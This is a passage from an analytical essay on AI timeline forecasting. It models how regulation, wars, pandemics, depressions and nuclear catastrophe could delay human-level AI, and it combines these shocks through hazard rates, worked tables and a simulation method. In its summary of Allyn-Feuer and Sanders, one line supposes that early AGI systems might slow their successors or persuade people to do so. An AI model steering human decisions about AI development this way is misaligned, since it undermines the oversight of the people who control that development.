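| Years until AI without disruption | Chance of a slowdown first, at 2% throughout | Chance of a slowdown first, with a late rise to 20% |
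| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4% | 27% |
| 5 | 10% | 31% |
| 20 | 33% | 49% |

With the late rise, even someone who expects AI within two years has to allow a chance of more than one in four that a deliberate slowdown will happen first. This estimate assumes that governments notice the danger and act in time. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time everyone agrees an Automated Coder exists, companies may already have built something more dangerous. A treaty takes even longer, because at least two governments have to agree on how to verify it.

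Deliberate slowdowns are also hard to separate from the technical forecast, because advances in AI can make them more likely. Suppose the technical forecast is that human-level AI is five years away, with a 10% chance of a five-year halt before it arrives. The average forecast is then 5.5 years. An impressive new model then cuts the technical forecast to two years but raises the chance of a halt to 40%. The average falls to 4 years, a drop of 1.5 years, while the technical forecast has fallen by three. Someone who saw only the change in the average would underestimate the technical progress.

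Restrictions can also distort the data behind forecasts. If a government keeps the best models off the market, public benchmarks will understate AI's capabilities. If companies move chips into safety research, progress will slow even though the technology has not become harder to improve. Forecasts that leave out deliberate slowdowns, as the AI Futures Project's now do, still need to correct for these effects in their data.

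While AI remains near its present level, a hazard rate of 2–5% a year seems reasonable for a slowdown that delays human-level AI by at least a year. The rate rises to perhaps 10–20% in the final year or two before human-level AI. These figures are judgements, but the lower end is close to the rate implied by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 70% chance of avoiding derailment by regulation before 2043. The industry's own calls for a slowdown and the government's willingness to hold back releases justify a higher rate, while the weakness of the September accord is a reason not to go much higher yet. If the forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 are right, the final year or two may already have begun.

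## Pandemics, nuclear war and other global catastrophes

The shocks described so far would mostly delay human-level AI by months or a few years. A nuclear war or an extremely deadly pandemic could delay it by decades or prevent it altogether. Such events are rare enough that they hardly change a forecast's median date, but they have a large effect on its latest dates and on the chance that human-level AI never arrives.

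### Why the median hardly moves

Suppose a catastrophe has a hazard rate of 0.5% a year and would halt AI progress for 50 years, after which work would resume where it left off. Ada's hazard rate for AI is still 10% a year. The dates below come from the formulas for the earlier ten-year halt, with 0.5% in place of 3% and 50 years in place of ten. The last column shows what happens if the halt is permanent.

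| | No catastrophe | 50-year halt | Permanent halt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 6.9 years | 7.1 years | 7.1 years |
| 90th percentile | 23 years | 28 years | 28 years |
| 95th percentile | 30 years | 53 years | 57 years |
| 99th percentile | 46 years | 79 years | Never |
| Chance of no AI after 50 years | 0.7% | 5.3% | 5.3% |

The median moves by only two months, because the chance of a catastrophe in the first seven years is about 3%. The average wait rises much more with a 50-year halt, from 10 years to 12.4, because the wait is very long in a few futures.

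The median and 90th percentile are the same whether the halt lasts 50 years or forever. Whether civilisation would recover affects the forecast only for dates beyond the 80% interval, so a forecaster who reports only that interval can ignore it.

Catastrophe risk has a larger effect on later forecasts of human-level AI. If the undisrupted median is 24 years away, close to the 2026 expert panel's date, the same risk moves the median by about two years, and there is a 15% chance that a catastrophe strikes before human-level AI arrives.

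### How likely a catastrophe is

The best-known forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that it is unclear whether any event in recorded history has been that deadly.

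The nuclear forecasts below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, the pathogen forecasts from its *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* and the totals from its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The 2024 row comes from *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters. The 2026 row comes from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). All figures are medians, and the last column converts them to constant hazard rates.

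| Event | Year asked | Experts | Superforecasters | Hazard rate per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2022 | 8% | 4% | 0.05–0.11% |
| An engineered pathogen does so by 2100 | 2022 | 3% | 0.8% | 0.01–0.04% |
| A natural pathogen does so by 2100 | 2022 | 0.85% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Any cause does so by 2100 | 2022 | 20% | 9% | 0.12–0.29% |
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people before 2045 | 2024 | 5% | 1% | 0.05–0.25% |
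| Any cause kills over 10% of humanity by 2100, if AI progress is rapid | 2026 | 15% | – | 0.22% |

These figures are rough. A catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity kills about 80 times as many people as one that kills 10 million, so it should be much less likely, but the superforecasters' answers imply nearly the same hazard rate for both. The expert groups were also small, and only seven specialists in biological risk answered the final questions about pathogens. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between experts and superforecasters.

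Individual forecasters can disagree even more. Samotsvety (2024), a group with a strong forecasting record, estimated the chance that an accident involving biological or chemical agents would kill more than a million people in a single year during the next decade. Its members' answers ranged from 0.8% to 10%.

The totals also include catastrophes caused by AI, many of which would come too late to delay human-level AI. In the 2026 survey's "rapid" scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. Under that scenario, the median expert estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 were 15% for all causes and 10% for AI-related ones. Subtracting medians is not exact, but it leaves roughly 5% for all other causes, or 0.07% a year.

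AI could cause a catastrophe before it reaches human level. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, forecasters expected the risk of a human-caused epidemic to rise if AI enabled many non-experts to synthesise influenza. They thought two safeguards together, including screening customers and orders, would bring the risk back close to its starting level.

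### Deaths are a poor measure of lost chips

The chip supply might survive a catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions of people but be destroyed by one that kills far fewer. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, examined a hypothetical Soviet attack on American oil refineries with ten missiles. The attack would have destroyed nearly two-thirds of the country's refining capacity and killed up to five million people, about 2% of the population.

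Advanced chip-making is more concentrated than oil refining ever was. It depends on foundries in Taiwan, memory factories in South Korea and lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. The experts consulted by Williams and colleagues spread the risk of nuclear catastrophe fairly evenly over five conflicts. Three of these (Russia against NATO, China against America, and war in Korea) could directly destroy a critical part of the chip supply. A war between India and Pakistan or between Israel and Iran would probably affect the supply only through trade or the climate.

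A nuclear war could also cut off the electricity that existing chips need, and rebuilding would compete for surviving workers with food production and housing. Scher and colleagues thought that replacing the world's AI chips and the factories that make them could take a decade or more even in peacetime. After a large nuclear war, the delay could easily be several decades.

The severity of a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight, was a major source of disagreement in the tournament. Some forecasters thought even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic one, while others doubted that a global war would. If the pessimists are right, a distant war could stop AI research by causing famine, even if it damaged no chip factories.

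Some of this risk overlaps with the risk of a war over Taiwan, discussed earlier. Williams and colleagues report that the median expert put the chance of a Chinese invasion by 2030 at 25%, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe. If that means a rise from 5% to 10%, about half the total nuclear risk lies in futures where China invades. Adding the full nuclear risk to the full risk of a Taiwan war would therefore count those futures twice.

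A pandemic leaves buildings and machines intact but can keep people away from them. Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, considers a pandemic that kills half of humanity. She expects power, water and food systems to keep running in at least some regions. But one expert told her that currencies and international trade might collapse if 40% of people died or stopped working. Advanced chip-making would probably stop if trade collapsed, because no region can make the chips alone.

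Smaller pandemics are much more common. Williams reports that when tournament teams estimated how often a pathogen has killed more than 1% of humanity within five years, their most common answer was 0.3–0.35% a year. *The Coronavirus and the Great Influenza Pandemic* (Barro, Ursúa and Weng, 2020) estimates that one such pandemic, the 1918 influenza, killed about 2% of the world's population and reduced output per person by about 6% in a typical country. That drop in output is comparable to a severe recession, and would be unlikely to stop AI development for decades.

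Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate an 18% chance that a natural pandemic kills over 1% of humanity within 20 years, but only a 5% chance that one delays transformative AGI beyond 2043. They add another 5% for engineered pandemics, which leaves a 90% chance that neither kind causes such a delay.

A hazard rate of 0.1–0.3% a year seems reasonable for a catastrophe that halts AI development for decades, though this is a judgement. The 0.5% in the example above is deliberately high. In Ada's forecast, a rate of 0.1–0.3% gives a 1–3% chance that such a catastrophe happens before human-level AI arrives.

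### What Covid-19 did to AI

Covid-19 provides the only direct evidence of how a pandemic affects modern AI development. The World Health Organization estimates that it caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, or 0.2% of the world's population.

Chip production grew throughout the pandemic. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, worldwide sales rose from $412 billion in 2019 to $440 billion in 2020, $556 billion in 2021 and $574 billion in 2022. TSMC's revenue more than doubled over the same period. The chip shortage came largely from a surge in demand, as people bought computers to work at home. Car makers suffered most because they had cancelled orders early on and could not regain their places in the queue.

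The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted research more than chip-making, but AI was one of the less affected fields. Myers, Tham and colleagues surveyed about 4,500 American and European scientists in April 2020 for *Unequal effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientists*. Their average working week had fallen from 61 hours to 54. Scientists who needed physical laboratories lost 30–40% of their research time, while computer scientists and mathematicians lost much less. Submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose from about 6,700 in 2019 to about 9,500 in 2020.

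AI kept improving quickly. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and released ChatGPT in November 2022. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, and GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022, took around 2 × 10^25 by outside estimates. That is roughly a fivefold or sixfold increase each year, in line with the longer trend.

This record makes a delay of a year or more unlikely, since such a delay would have cut the compute used by the largest models to about a quarter of what it was. A three-month delay is still possible, because it would have reduced compute by only about 30%, which is too little to notice among so few models.

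Covid-19 was also unusually easy for the chip industry to withstand. Taiwan recorded only seven deaths from it in 2020, and AI researchers could work from home. If a virus killed 5% of working-age adults and spread through Taiwan and South Korea, factory staff might refuse to come to work. The lack of a clear delay in 2020–22 is weak evidence of how long they would stay away.

### Whether a damaged civilisation would recover

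The 50-year halt in the example assumes that civilisation eventually regains its technology. Getting from the first transistor, in 1947, to ChatGPT took 75 years. Survivors who still had books, working computers and some industry could plausibly repeat that progress faster, because they would know which designs work. They would also have today's algorithms if someone had kept a copy.

If they lost industry and agriculture completely, recovery would take much longer. Rodriguez tried to estimate how long in a rough draft from 2019–20:

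1. She asks how long farming societies would take to industrialise if history ran again. Her best guess is about 10,000 years. Her pessimistic figure is 90,000 years, which supposes that Britain's industrial revolution came unusually early.
2. She guesses that leftover tools, materials and knowledge would make recovery 3 to 90 times faster.
3. Dividing the first figures by the second gives about 100–3,700 years in the best case and 1,000–33,000 years in the pessimistic one.
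4. She compares these times with the rate at which natural causes might wipe out humanity, about once in 870,000 years. That gives a 97–99.99% chance of recovering before extinction.

The last step overstates the odds of recovery because it treats natural extinction as the only thing that can prevent it, ignoring the possibility that people survive indefinitely without industrialising again. Rodriguez warns that parts of the draft are probably wrong. She now thinks stagnation is more likely than she did when she wrote it, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

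In his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill also expects humanity to recover, even if 99% of people died. Haydn Belfield, who studies global catastrophes, likewise thinks that extinction after a collapse and a collapse with no recovery are both unlikely. He gives this view in a comment on *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a Happier World video based on a chapter of MacAskill's book.

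The main reason to doubt that survivors could rebuild industry is the loss of accessible fossil fuels. The first industrial societies ran on coal that was easy to reach, and much of that is gone. MacAskill (2022) acknowledges that Lewis Dartnell, who has written a book on rebuilding civilisation, thinks reindustrialising without fossil fuels would be difficult. It could still be possible, and survivors could recycle metal from old cities instead of mining it. But relying on low-grade energy would especially slow the return of chip-making, since chip factories need very pure materials and a large, steady supply of electricity.

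Recovering once also doesn't guarantee that a civilisation will reach human-level AI. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* argues that people wrongly treat one recovery as proof that humanity can recover as many times as necessary. Each civilisation uses up some of the easiest-to-extract resources, which leaves less for the next. A recovering society might also regain nuclear weapons long before advanced chips. If the two were 80 years apart and the risk of catastrophe were 0.3% a year, the chance of another catastrophe in between would be about one in five.

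These arguments imply a gap in the forecast at very late dates. Most of Ada's probability falls within the next few decades. A small part falls around the end of this century, after catastrophes that leave industry partly intact, and an even smaller part is spread over hundreds or thousands of years. A smooth curve fitted to the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles would not have this shape, so a forecaster should state the chance of arrival after 2100 separately.

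### The chance that human-level AI never arrives

Human extinction would be the surest way for a catastrophe to prevent human-level AI, but it is also one of the least likely. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%. Much of this risk came from AI itself, which would probably cause extinction only after reaching human level. Hadshar lists the superforecasters' medians for other causes as 0.074% for nuclear weapons and 0.012% for pathogens. Specialists gave 0.55% for nuclear weapons and about 1% for pathogens. The chance of extinction before human-level AI is lower than these figures, because AI may arrive well before 2100.

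Human-level AI is therefore more likely to be prevented by a long collapse than by extinction, though a collapse may only delay it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that a war, pandemic or depression could stop AI development for decades and still leave time to finish it before 2100. Such an event would prevent AI this century only if people permanently lost the ability or the desire to build it. For example, survivors of a disaster caused by engineered viruses might decide to avoid other dangerous technologies too.

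The expert panel gives a 20% chance that most of its members will not agree before 2100 that AGI exists. That figure covers all these possibilities, along with technical failure, regulation and disagreement about whether the milestone has been met. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters instead estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports similar results, with medians of 75% for superforecasters and 85% for experts.

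Catastrophes can explain only part of the panel's 20%. If the chance of a catastrophe that halts AI development is 0.1–0.3% a year, catastrophes would account for about 3 to 9 of the 20 percentage points, even if every halt lasted beyond 2100. For someone who expects human-level AI within a decade, the chance of such a halt coming first is much lower, at 1–3%.

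## Combining the shocks into one forecast

Even when several shocks are each unlikely, it can be likely that at least one will happen. An event that happens once a century on average has an 18% chance of happening in the next 20 years. With five such independent events, the chance of at least one is 63%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made this point in 2023, in the fullest published attempt to combine the major shocks into one AI forecast.

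### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043. They meant AI that can do nearly all human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour, and that is already in use on a large scale. This milestone is much harder to reach than most in current forecasts. They divided the path to it into ten steps, estimated the chance of each step assuming the earlier ones succeed, and multiplied the results. They also made a rougher estimate for 2100.

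| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithms good enough for AGI | 60% | 85% |
| AGI learns faster than humans | 40% | Not needed |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 90% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 99% |
| *Technical steps combined* | *1.1%* | *57%* |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 90% |
| No derailment by AI-caused delay | 90% | 95% |
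| No derailment by war | 70% | 90% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by depression | 95% | 98% |
| *Shocks combined* | *38%* | *72%* |
| All ten steps | 0.4% | 41% |

Each figure for a shock is the share of futures otherwise on schedule that stay on schedule despite it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached the 2043 figures as follows:

- **War.** They put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, and the chance that such a war would push AGI past that year at 75%. Multiplying these gives a 30% chance of derailment. The 40% rests mainly on forecasts about Taiwan. Six superforecasters had given a 14% chance of a deadly conflict there within five years, which becomes 36% over fifteen years at a constant rate. The authors leaned towards lower figures, then raised their estimate because they expected AI progress to make war more likely.
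- **Depression.** They counted one depression that slowed technology in about 200 years of American history, which suggests a 10% chance in 20 years. They assumed that half of such depressions would delay AGI past 2043, so the chance of derailment is 5%. Their evidence from the 1930s is that American patent applications fell by more than 40% and did not recover until the 1960s.
- **Pandemics.** The 90% allows for a 5% risk from natural pandemics and 5% from engineered ones. For the second, existing forecasts implied a 2–6% chance of a severe engineered pandemic within 20 years. Some of these would come after AGI, which was a reason to halve the range, but AI could also make dangerous viruses easier to create, which was a reason to double it. They settled on 5%.
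- **Regulation and AI-caused delay.** These figures are guesses. The second covers the possibility that early AGI systems slow down the development of their successors or persuade people to do so.

Removing all five shocks would raise the final estimate only from 0.4% to 1.1%, so the low figure comes mostly from the technical steps.

### Technical estimates that progress has overtaken

The estimate for chips and electricity averaged seven equally likely cases. The chance of getting enough chips and the power to run them ranged from 98% in the easiest case, where AGI needed fewer than 100,000 wafers of chips, to below 1% in the hardest, where it needed more than a billion. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were pessimistic about the harder cases partly because they thought a single company might find it extremely difficult to raise $100 billion for such a speculative project. Anthropic's computing commitments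 alone now total nine times that amount. The billion-wafer case is still far out of reach, but the middle cases now look much easier.

The 16% for running costs also looks too low. It starts from an estimate that the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, and assumes an 80% chance that AGI would need within a factor of 10,000 of that amount. Current models can do about a week of software work with far less compute than the central estimate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also doubted that AI would rapidly speed up technical progress, but METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace suggests that it already has. Their milestone also requires cheap robots and physical skills, and success with software is weaker evidence about those.

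A better technical outlook makes their shock estimates too pessimistic as well. They assumed that if transformative AGI came by 2043, it would probably come in the last five years, when even a short delay would push it past 2043. They advise anyone who expects it within five or ten years to use much lower probabilities of derailment. Many forecasters now expect at least the earlier milestones that soon.

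### When the chances can be multiplied

Multiplication gives the right answer even for closely related events, provided that each chance is conditional on the steps before it. For three steps,

P(*A* and *B* and *C*) = P(*A*) × P(*B*, given *A*) × P(*C*, given *A* and *B*).

The usual mistake is to estimate the chance of each step without assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had divided the contest into six stages and given Trump even odds in each. But a candidate who has won five stages is probably strong enough to have better than even odds in the sixth.

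If each of the five shock estimates was made without considering the other shocks, the chance of avoiding all of them could be anywhere from 15% to 70%. It is 15% if no two derailments happen in the same future, because their probabilities then add up to 85% (30% + 10% + 30% + 10% + 5%). It is 70% if they all fall within the same 30% of futures. The relationship between war and regulation matters most, since these are the two largest risks. The headline forecast would still be between 0.2% and 0.7%, however the shocks are related.

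In the online discussion of the paper, one of the authors said they had tried to estimate each shock assuming the others did not occur. If they succeeded, 38% is the right product. But their written reasoning shows little sign of that adjustment. It corrects ordinary forecasts of war for AI progress, but not for the absence of regulation or depression. The risk of war might well be higher if no government restrains AI, and the risk of depression should be lower in peacetime.

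### Objections to the shock estimates

Critics found one clear case where an estimate failed to condition on earlier steps. Much of the war estimate depends on the world's reliance on Taiwan for chips, but an earlier step assumes that chip production has expanded enormously, which would probably make Taiwan less critical. The author who replied agreed and said the war estimate might be based too closely on where chip factories are now.

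Another reader suspected that the paper double-counted some of the risk. The author replied that the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past century looked fairly independent. The reader answered that the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War seemed to depend on one another, and suggested putting every delay into a single category. The reader's argument is stronger on war and depression, since many of the economic collapses in Barro's historical count came with the world wars. But as the author then pointed out, a forecaster would still have to estimate the single category from the rates of separate events.

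The list also includes five events that could delay AGI but none that could speed it up. A critic proposed adding three: an international race, breakthroughs from an early but expensive AGI, and an investment boom. If each had a 5% chance of bringing about AGI by 2043 when it would otherwise have come later, the forecast probability of AGI by that date would rise from 0.4% to about 14%. Even at 1% each, it would rise to about 3%. The author agreed that the paper had given these events no probability and that including them was reasonable.

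A 5% chance for each seems high, because a boom is unlikely to rescue a technology that is decades behind. But even small chances matter a lot here, because harmful shocks can affect only the 1% of futures that were on schedule, whereas helpful ones can affect the other 99%. *Forecasting Factors That Will Either Hinder Or Accelerate AI Progress* (Gettel, 2026) covers governance, public resistance and limited infrastructure as factors that could slow AI, and market competition and geopolitical rivalry as factors that could speed it up. Gettel deliberately offers a qualitative framework without a precise date, so a forecaster would still have to add probabilities and delays.

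Another problem with a fixed deadline is that it treats a one-month delay and a fifty-year delay alike if both push AGI past the date. Suppose that in the futures where AGI arrives by 2043, the arrival dates are spread evenly over the last five years. A two-year delay then makes 40% of those futures miss the deadline. With Ada's constant hazard rate of 10% a year, the same delay at the start makes only about 3% of successes miss a 20-year deadline. The effect also appears in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates, where moving the deadline from 2043 to 2100 raises the chance of avoiding derailment from 38% to 72%, even though there are 57 more years in which a shock could happen. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply another forecast by their 38%.

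Finally, some shocks may come too late to matter. One critic argued that if the technical steps finish just before 2043, little time remains for a war or pandemic to derail them. The author explained that the derailments come earlier, in futures that would otherwise have met the deadline. That definition is coherent, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also raise their estimates of the risks of war and regulation because they expect governments to react to AGI. That extra risk applies only between the first signs of AGI and its arrival in cheap, widespread form. They expect this interval to be long. If it is short, they have overstated the risk.

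### A step-by-step simulation

These problems largely disappear if a forecaster keeps track of dates instead of multiplying chances of success. A short computer program can play out thousands of possible futures, one at a time:

1. Draw an arrival date from the undisrupted forecast. If it is nine years away, AI needs nine years of normal progress.
2. Move forward one month at a time. In an ordinary month, add one month of progress.
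3. Each month, use the hazard rates to decide whether a war, crash, slowdown or catastrophe begins.
4. For each shock, draw its length and the speed of progress while it lasts. A complete freeze adds no progress, a slump might add half a month per month, and a large public programme might add more than a month. This allows delays to be negative. If chips or money accumulate during the shock, let progress run faster afterwards.
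5. Let shocks change one another's chances. A depression might raise the hazard rate of war, for example. When two shocks overlap, decide how fast progress would be under both, so as not to count the same lost months twice.
6. Tie AI-driven disruptions to the progress that remains. The hazard rate of a deliberate slowdown might rise from 2% to 20% a year when AI is 18 months away.
7. Stop when progress reaches the amount needed, and ignore any later shock. If a catastrophe ends AI research for good, record that AI never arrives.
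8. Repeat 10,000 times, then report the median, the percentiles and the chance of arrival by several dates.

One simulated future might look like this, with AI needing nine years of normal progress:

| Years from now | Event | Progress per year | Total progress by the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 3 | None | 1 | 3.0 years |
| 3 to 5 | War, with a recession beginning halfway through | 0.5 | 4.0 years |
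| 5 to 6 | Recession continues | 0.7 | 4.7 years |
| 6 to 8 | Government programme | 1.25 | 7.2 years |
| 8 to 9 | None | 1 | 8.2 years |
| 9 to 10 | Agreed pause | 0 | 8.2 years |
| 10 to 10.8 | None | 1 | 9.0 years |

AI arrives 1.8 years late. The war delays it by a year, the rest of the recession by 0.3 years and the pause by another year, while the government programme brings it forward by half a year. If the simulation had also drawn a pandemic for year 12, the arrival date would be the same.

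With 10,000 simulated futures, random variation changes the estimated chance of AI by a given date by only about one percentage point. Errors in the inputs will be much larger, so the program should include uncertainty about them. Suppose a forecaster thinks the hazard rate of war is equally likely to be 2% or 10% a year. The program should choose one of the two rates at random at the start of each future and keep it, which gives a 60% chance of war within 20 years. Using the average rate of 6% in every future would give 70%, which is too high.

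### Three outcomes worked by hand

A forecaster without a program can get a rough answer from a few outcomes. Take Ada's hazard rate of 10% a year and suppose that any shock happens immediately. There is a 60% chance of no shock, a 25% chance of a two-year delay and a 15% chance of an eight-year delay. These probabilities are only for illustration. From year eight onwards, the chance that AI has still not arrived is

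0.6 × e^(−0.1*t*) + 0.25 × e^(−0.1(*t* − 2)) + 0.15 × e^(−0.1(*t* − 8)).

This falls to one half at 9.1 years. The table also shows two variations. In one, the chance of the eight-year delay rises to 25% and the chance of no shock falls to 50%. In the other, ten of the original 60 percentage points for no shock go to a government programme that raises the hazard rate of AI to 15%.

| | Median | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
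| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No shocks possible | 6.9 years | 39% | 63% | 86% |
| Three outcomes | 9.1 years | 30% | 54% | 83% |
| Severe delay more likely | 10.0 years | 26% | 50% | 82% |
| Government programme possible | 8.8 years | 31% | 56% | 84% |

The average delay across the three outcomes is 1.7 years, but the median moves 2.2 years later. Adding the average delay to Ada's median, or averaging the medians of the three outcomes, gives 8.6 years, which is too early. In the severe case AI can't arrive at all in the first eight years, so the other two outcomes take longer to bring the total chance up to 50%.

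Counting every shock as a failure would be a bigger mistake. Multiplying Ada's ten-year chance of 63% by the 60% chance of no shock gives 38%, but the correct figure is 54%, because human-level AI still arrives within ten years in many of the futures where a shock delays it. The shocks reduce her chance to 76% of its original value at five years, 86% at ten and 96% at twenty, so no single multiplier works for every date.

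Assuming that shocks happen immediately makes the delay look longer. If the same 40% chance of a shock is spread over ten years at a constant hazard rate of 5.1% a year, and only the first shock counts, the median is 8.0 years and the ten-year chance is 57%. The median shifts half as much because AI arrives before the shock in many futures.

A forecaster should then change one input at a time to find out which ones matter:

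| Change to the three-outcome example | Median |
| --- | --- |
| None | 9.1 years |
| Mild delay lasts three years instead of two | 9.3 years |
| Severe delay lasts 12 years instead of eight | 9.5 years |
| Severe delay is permanent | 9.5 years |
| Severe delay has a 25% chance instead of 15% | 10.0 years |
| AI has a hazard rate of 8% a year instead of 10% | 10.7 years |
| AI has a hazard rate of 12% a year instead of 10% | 8.0 years |

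As with catastrophes, the chance of a severe shock affects the median forecast more than the shock's length does. Modest uncertainty about the technology affects it even more.

### When one shock leads to another

A reply to *AI 2027* shows how shocks can build on one another. Yitz (2025), in *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, keeps most of that scenario's technical assumptions but changes the politics, so that superhuman AI does not arrive this decade:

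1. In 2025 a trade war sends AI companies' shares down, and many smaller companies collapse. By the end of the year people are talking about a second Great Depression.
2. In early 2026 trade restrictions cut America off from most of Taiwan's chips, and American politicians lose interest in the island. The depression disrupts plans for chip factories elsewhere.
3. In late 2026 China invades, a year or two earlier than it had planned. TSMC's engineers destroy their factory to keep it out of Chinese hands, and replacing it will take more than four years.
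4. The chip shortage and public hostility to AI lead the president to limit the share of chips that the leading American company may use for itself.
5. By late 2027 developers have almost no room to increase compute, gains in efficiency are levelling off, and a new AI winter is beginning.

Yitz presents this story as semi-plausible, not as the most likely path. By the end of 2026, there had been no invasion or depression. AI was also more capable than in the story, where models at that point can manage only about a day of work.

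The connections are still useful to a forecaster, because they make the combination much more likely than if the shocks were independent. Suppose a depression has a 10% chance, an invasion 20% and a limit on AI companies' chips 20%. If the three are independent, the chance of all of them happening is 0.4%. If a depression raises the chance of invasion to 40%, and both together raise the chance of the limit to 60%, the chance of all three is 2.4%, six times as high.

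The connections between the shocks also lengthen the delays. An order that halved a developer's research compute would normally set it back six months, because its compute quadruples every year. In the scenario, the developer can't buy new chips, so it can't make up the loss until the factories are replaced. Losing TSMC also does more damage because the depression has already held back the alternatives.

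Kokotajlo thought it plausible that damage to Taiwan's chip production would prevent AGI by 2027, but complained that the story ends before showing what happens in 2028 and 2029. This is a serious gap for a forecaster, because a stall in 2027 could delay AGI by two years or twenty. Another reader estimated, using admittedly simplified assumptions, that even without Taiwan's factories both American and Chinese developers would reach comparable AI by 2030 or earlier. A third doubted the story's assumption that thousands of copies of an AI researcher would think too much alike to be worth more than about ten people.

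An example shows when connections between shocks matter most. Suppose a war and an investment slump each have a 20% chance of happening immediately. The war alone would delay AI by five years, and the slump alone by two. The table gives Ada's median for different assumptions about how likely the two are to coincide and how long the delay is if they do.

| | Slump falls within the war's delay (5 years) | Delays add up (7 years) | Slump prevents rebuilding (10 years) |
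| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| War and slump are independent | 8.5 years | 8.6 years | 8.7 years |
| War and slump always come together | 8.2 years | 8.8 years | 9.8 years |

If the slump falls within the war's delay, clustering makes the median earlier, because the chance of at least one shock drops from 36% to 20% and the second shock adds no further delay. If the slump stops anyone from rebuilding the factories, clustering delays the median by more than a year. To tell whether clustering makes the forecast earlier or later, a forecaster therefore has to estimate how long recovery from the first shock would take while the second was still going on.

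## Comparing, scoring and updating forecasts made under different conditions

The method for adding shocks to a forecast can also be used to compare two forecasts when only one of them includes shocks. It can show how much the forecasters disagree once both forecasts include them, but not which forecaster is right.

### Putting two forecasts on the same footing

1. Match the milestone. Move one forecast to the other's milestone, if possible using the same forecaster's estimate of the time between the two.
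2. Match the condition. List the shocks that each forecast counts, and choose one list for both.
3. Convert. Add the missing shocks to the forecast that leaves them out. To go the other way, guess an undisrupted forecast, add the shocks, and adjust the guess until the result matches the published overall forecast.
4. Subtract one date from the other. The remaining gap is disagreement about the technology, plus any errors in the earlier steps.

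The milestone comes first because shocks have more time to delay a distant milestone than a near one.

Kokotajlo's forecast, made in August 2026, assumes that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland and colleagues give his median for the Automated Coder as November 2027, with an 80% interval from January 2027 to April 2030. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, asked Metaculus users to forecast what will actually happen. To count, the AI must pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, and show skill in robotics. In spring 2026 the users' median was August 2032, 57 months after Kokotajlo's.

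| Step | Date | Months added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo's Automated Coder, as fast as feasible | November 2027 | – |
| Change the milestone to Top-Expert-Dominating AI | May 2029 | 18 |
| Add disruptions | February 2030 | 9 |
| Metaculus users' general AI, in fact | August 2032 | 30 |

The 18 months are the AI Futures Project's estimate of the time between its two milestones at full speed. The nine months are based on the assumptions that disruptions have a combined hazard rate of 20% a year, that the first one delays AI by 18 months, and that later ones add no further delay. This is roughly the sum of the earlier estimates for investment slumps, slowdowns and lost chips. Kokotajlo's uncertainty about the later milestone is assumed to have the same proportions as his uncertainty about the Automated Coder.

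AI then arrives within 3.5 years in two kinds of future. In 35% of futures, it needs less than two years, so it arrives in time even with a delay. In another 26%, it needs between two and 3.5 years, so it arrives in time only if no disruption comes first. The chance of no disruption is 58%. The total probability is 35% + 0.58 × 26%, or 50%, so the new median is 3.5 years after August 2026.

The condition therefore explains about nine of the 57 months. Doubling the hazard rate would raise that to 14. Skipping the first step and adding disruptions to the Automated Coder date would have lowered it to three.

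The milestone explains at least 18 months and possibly far more, because Top-Expert-Dominating AI doesn't need robotics. Metaculus forecasts give a rough measure of how much a definition can matter. In spring 2026, users' median for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, which sets an easier test, was April 2028. That is 52 months before their date for general AI, and neither question has a condition. In October 2025 the difference was 74 months. The last 30 months in the table could therefore come entirely from the harder definition, even if forecasters agree about how fast AI is improving.

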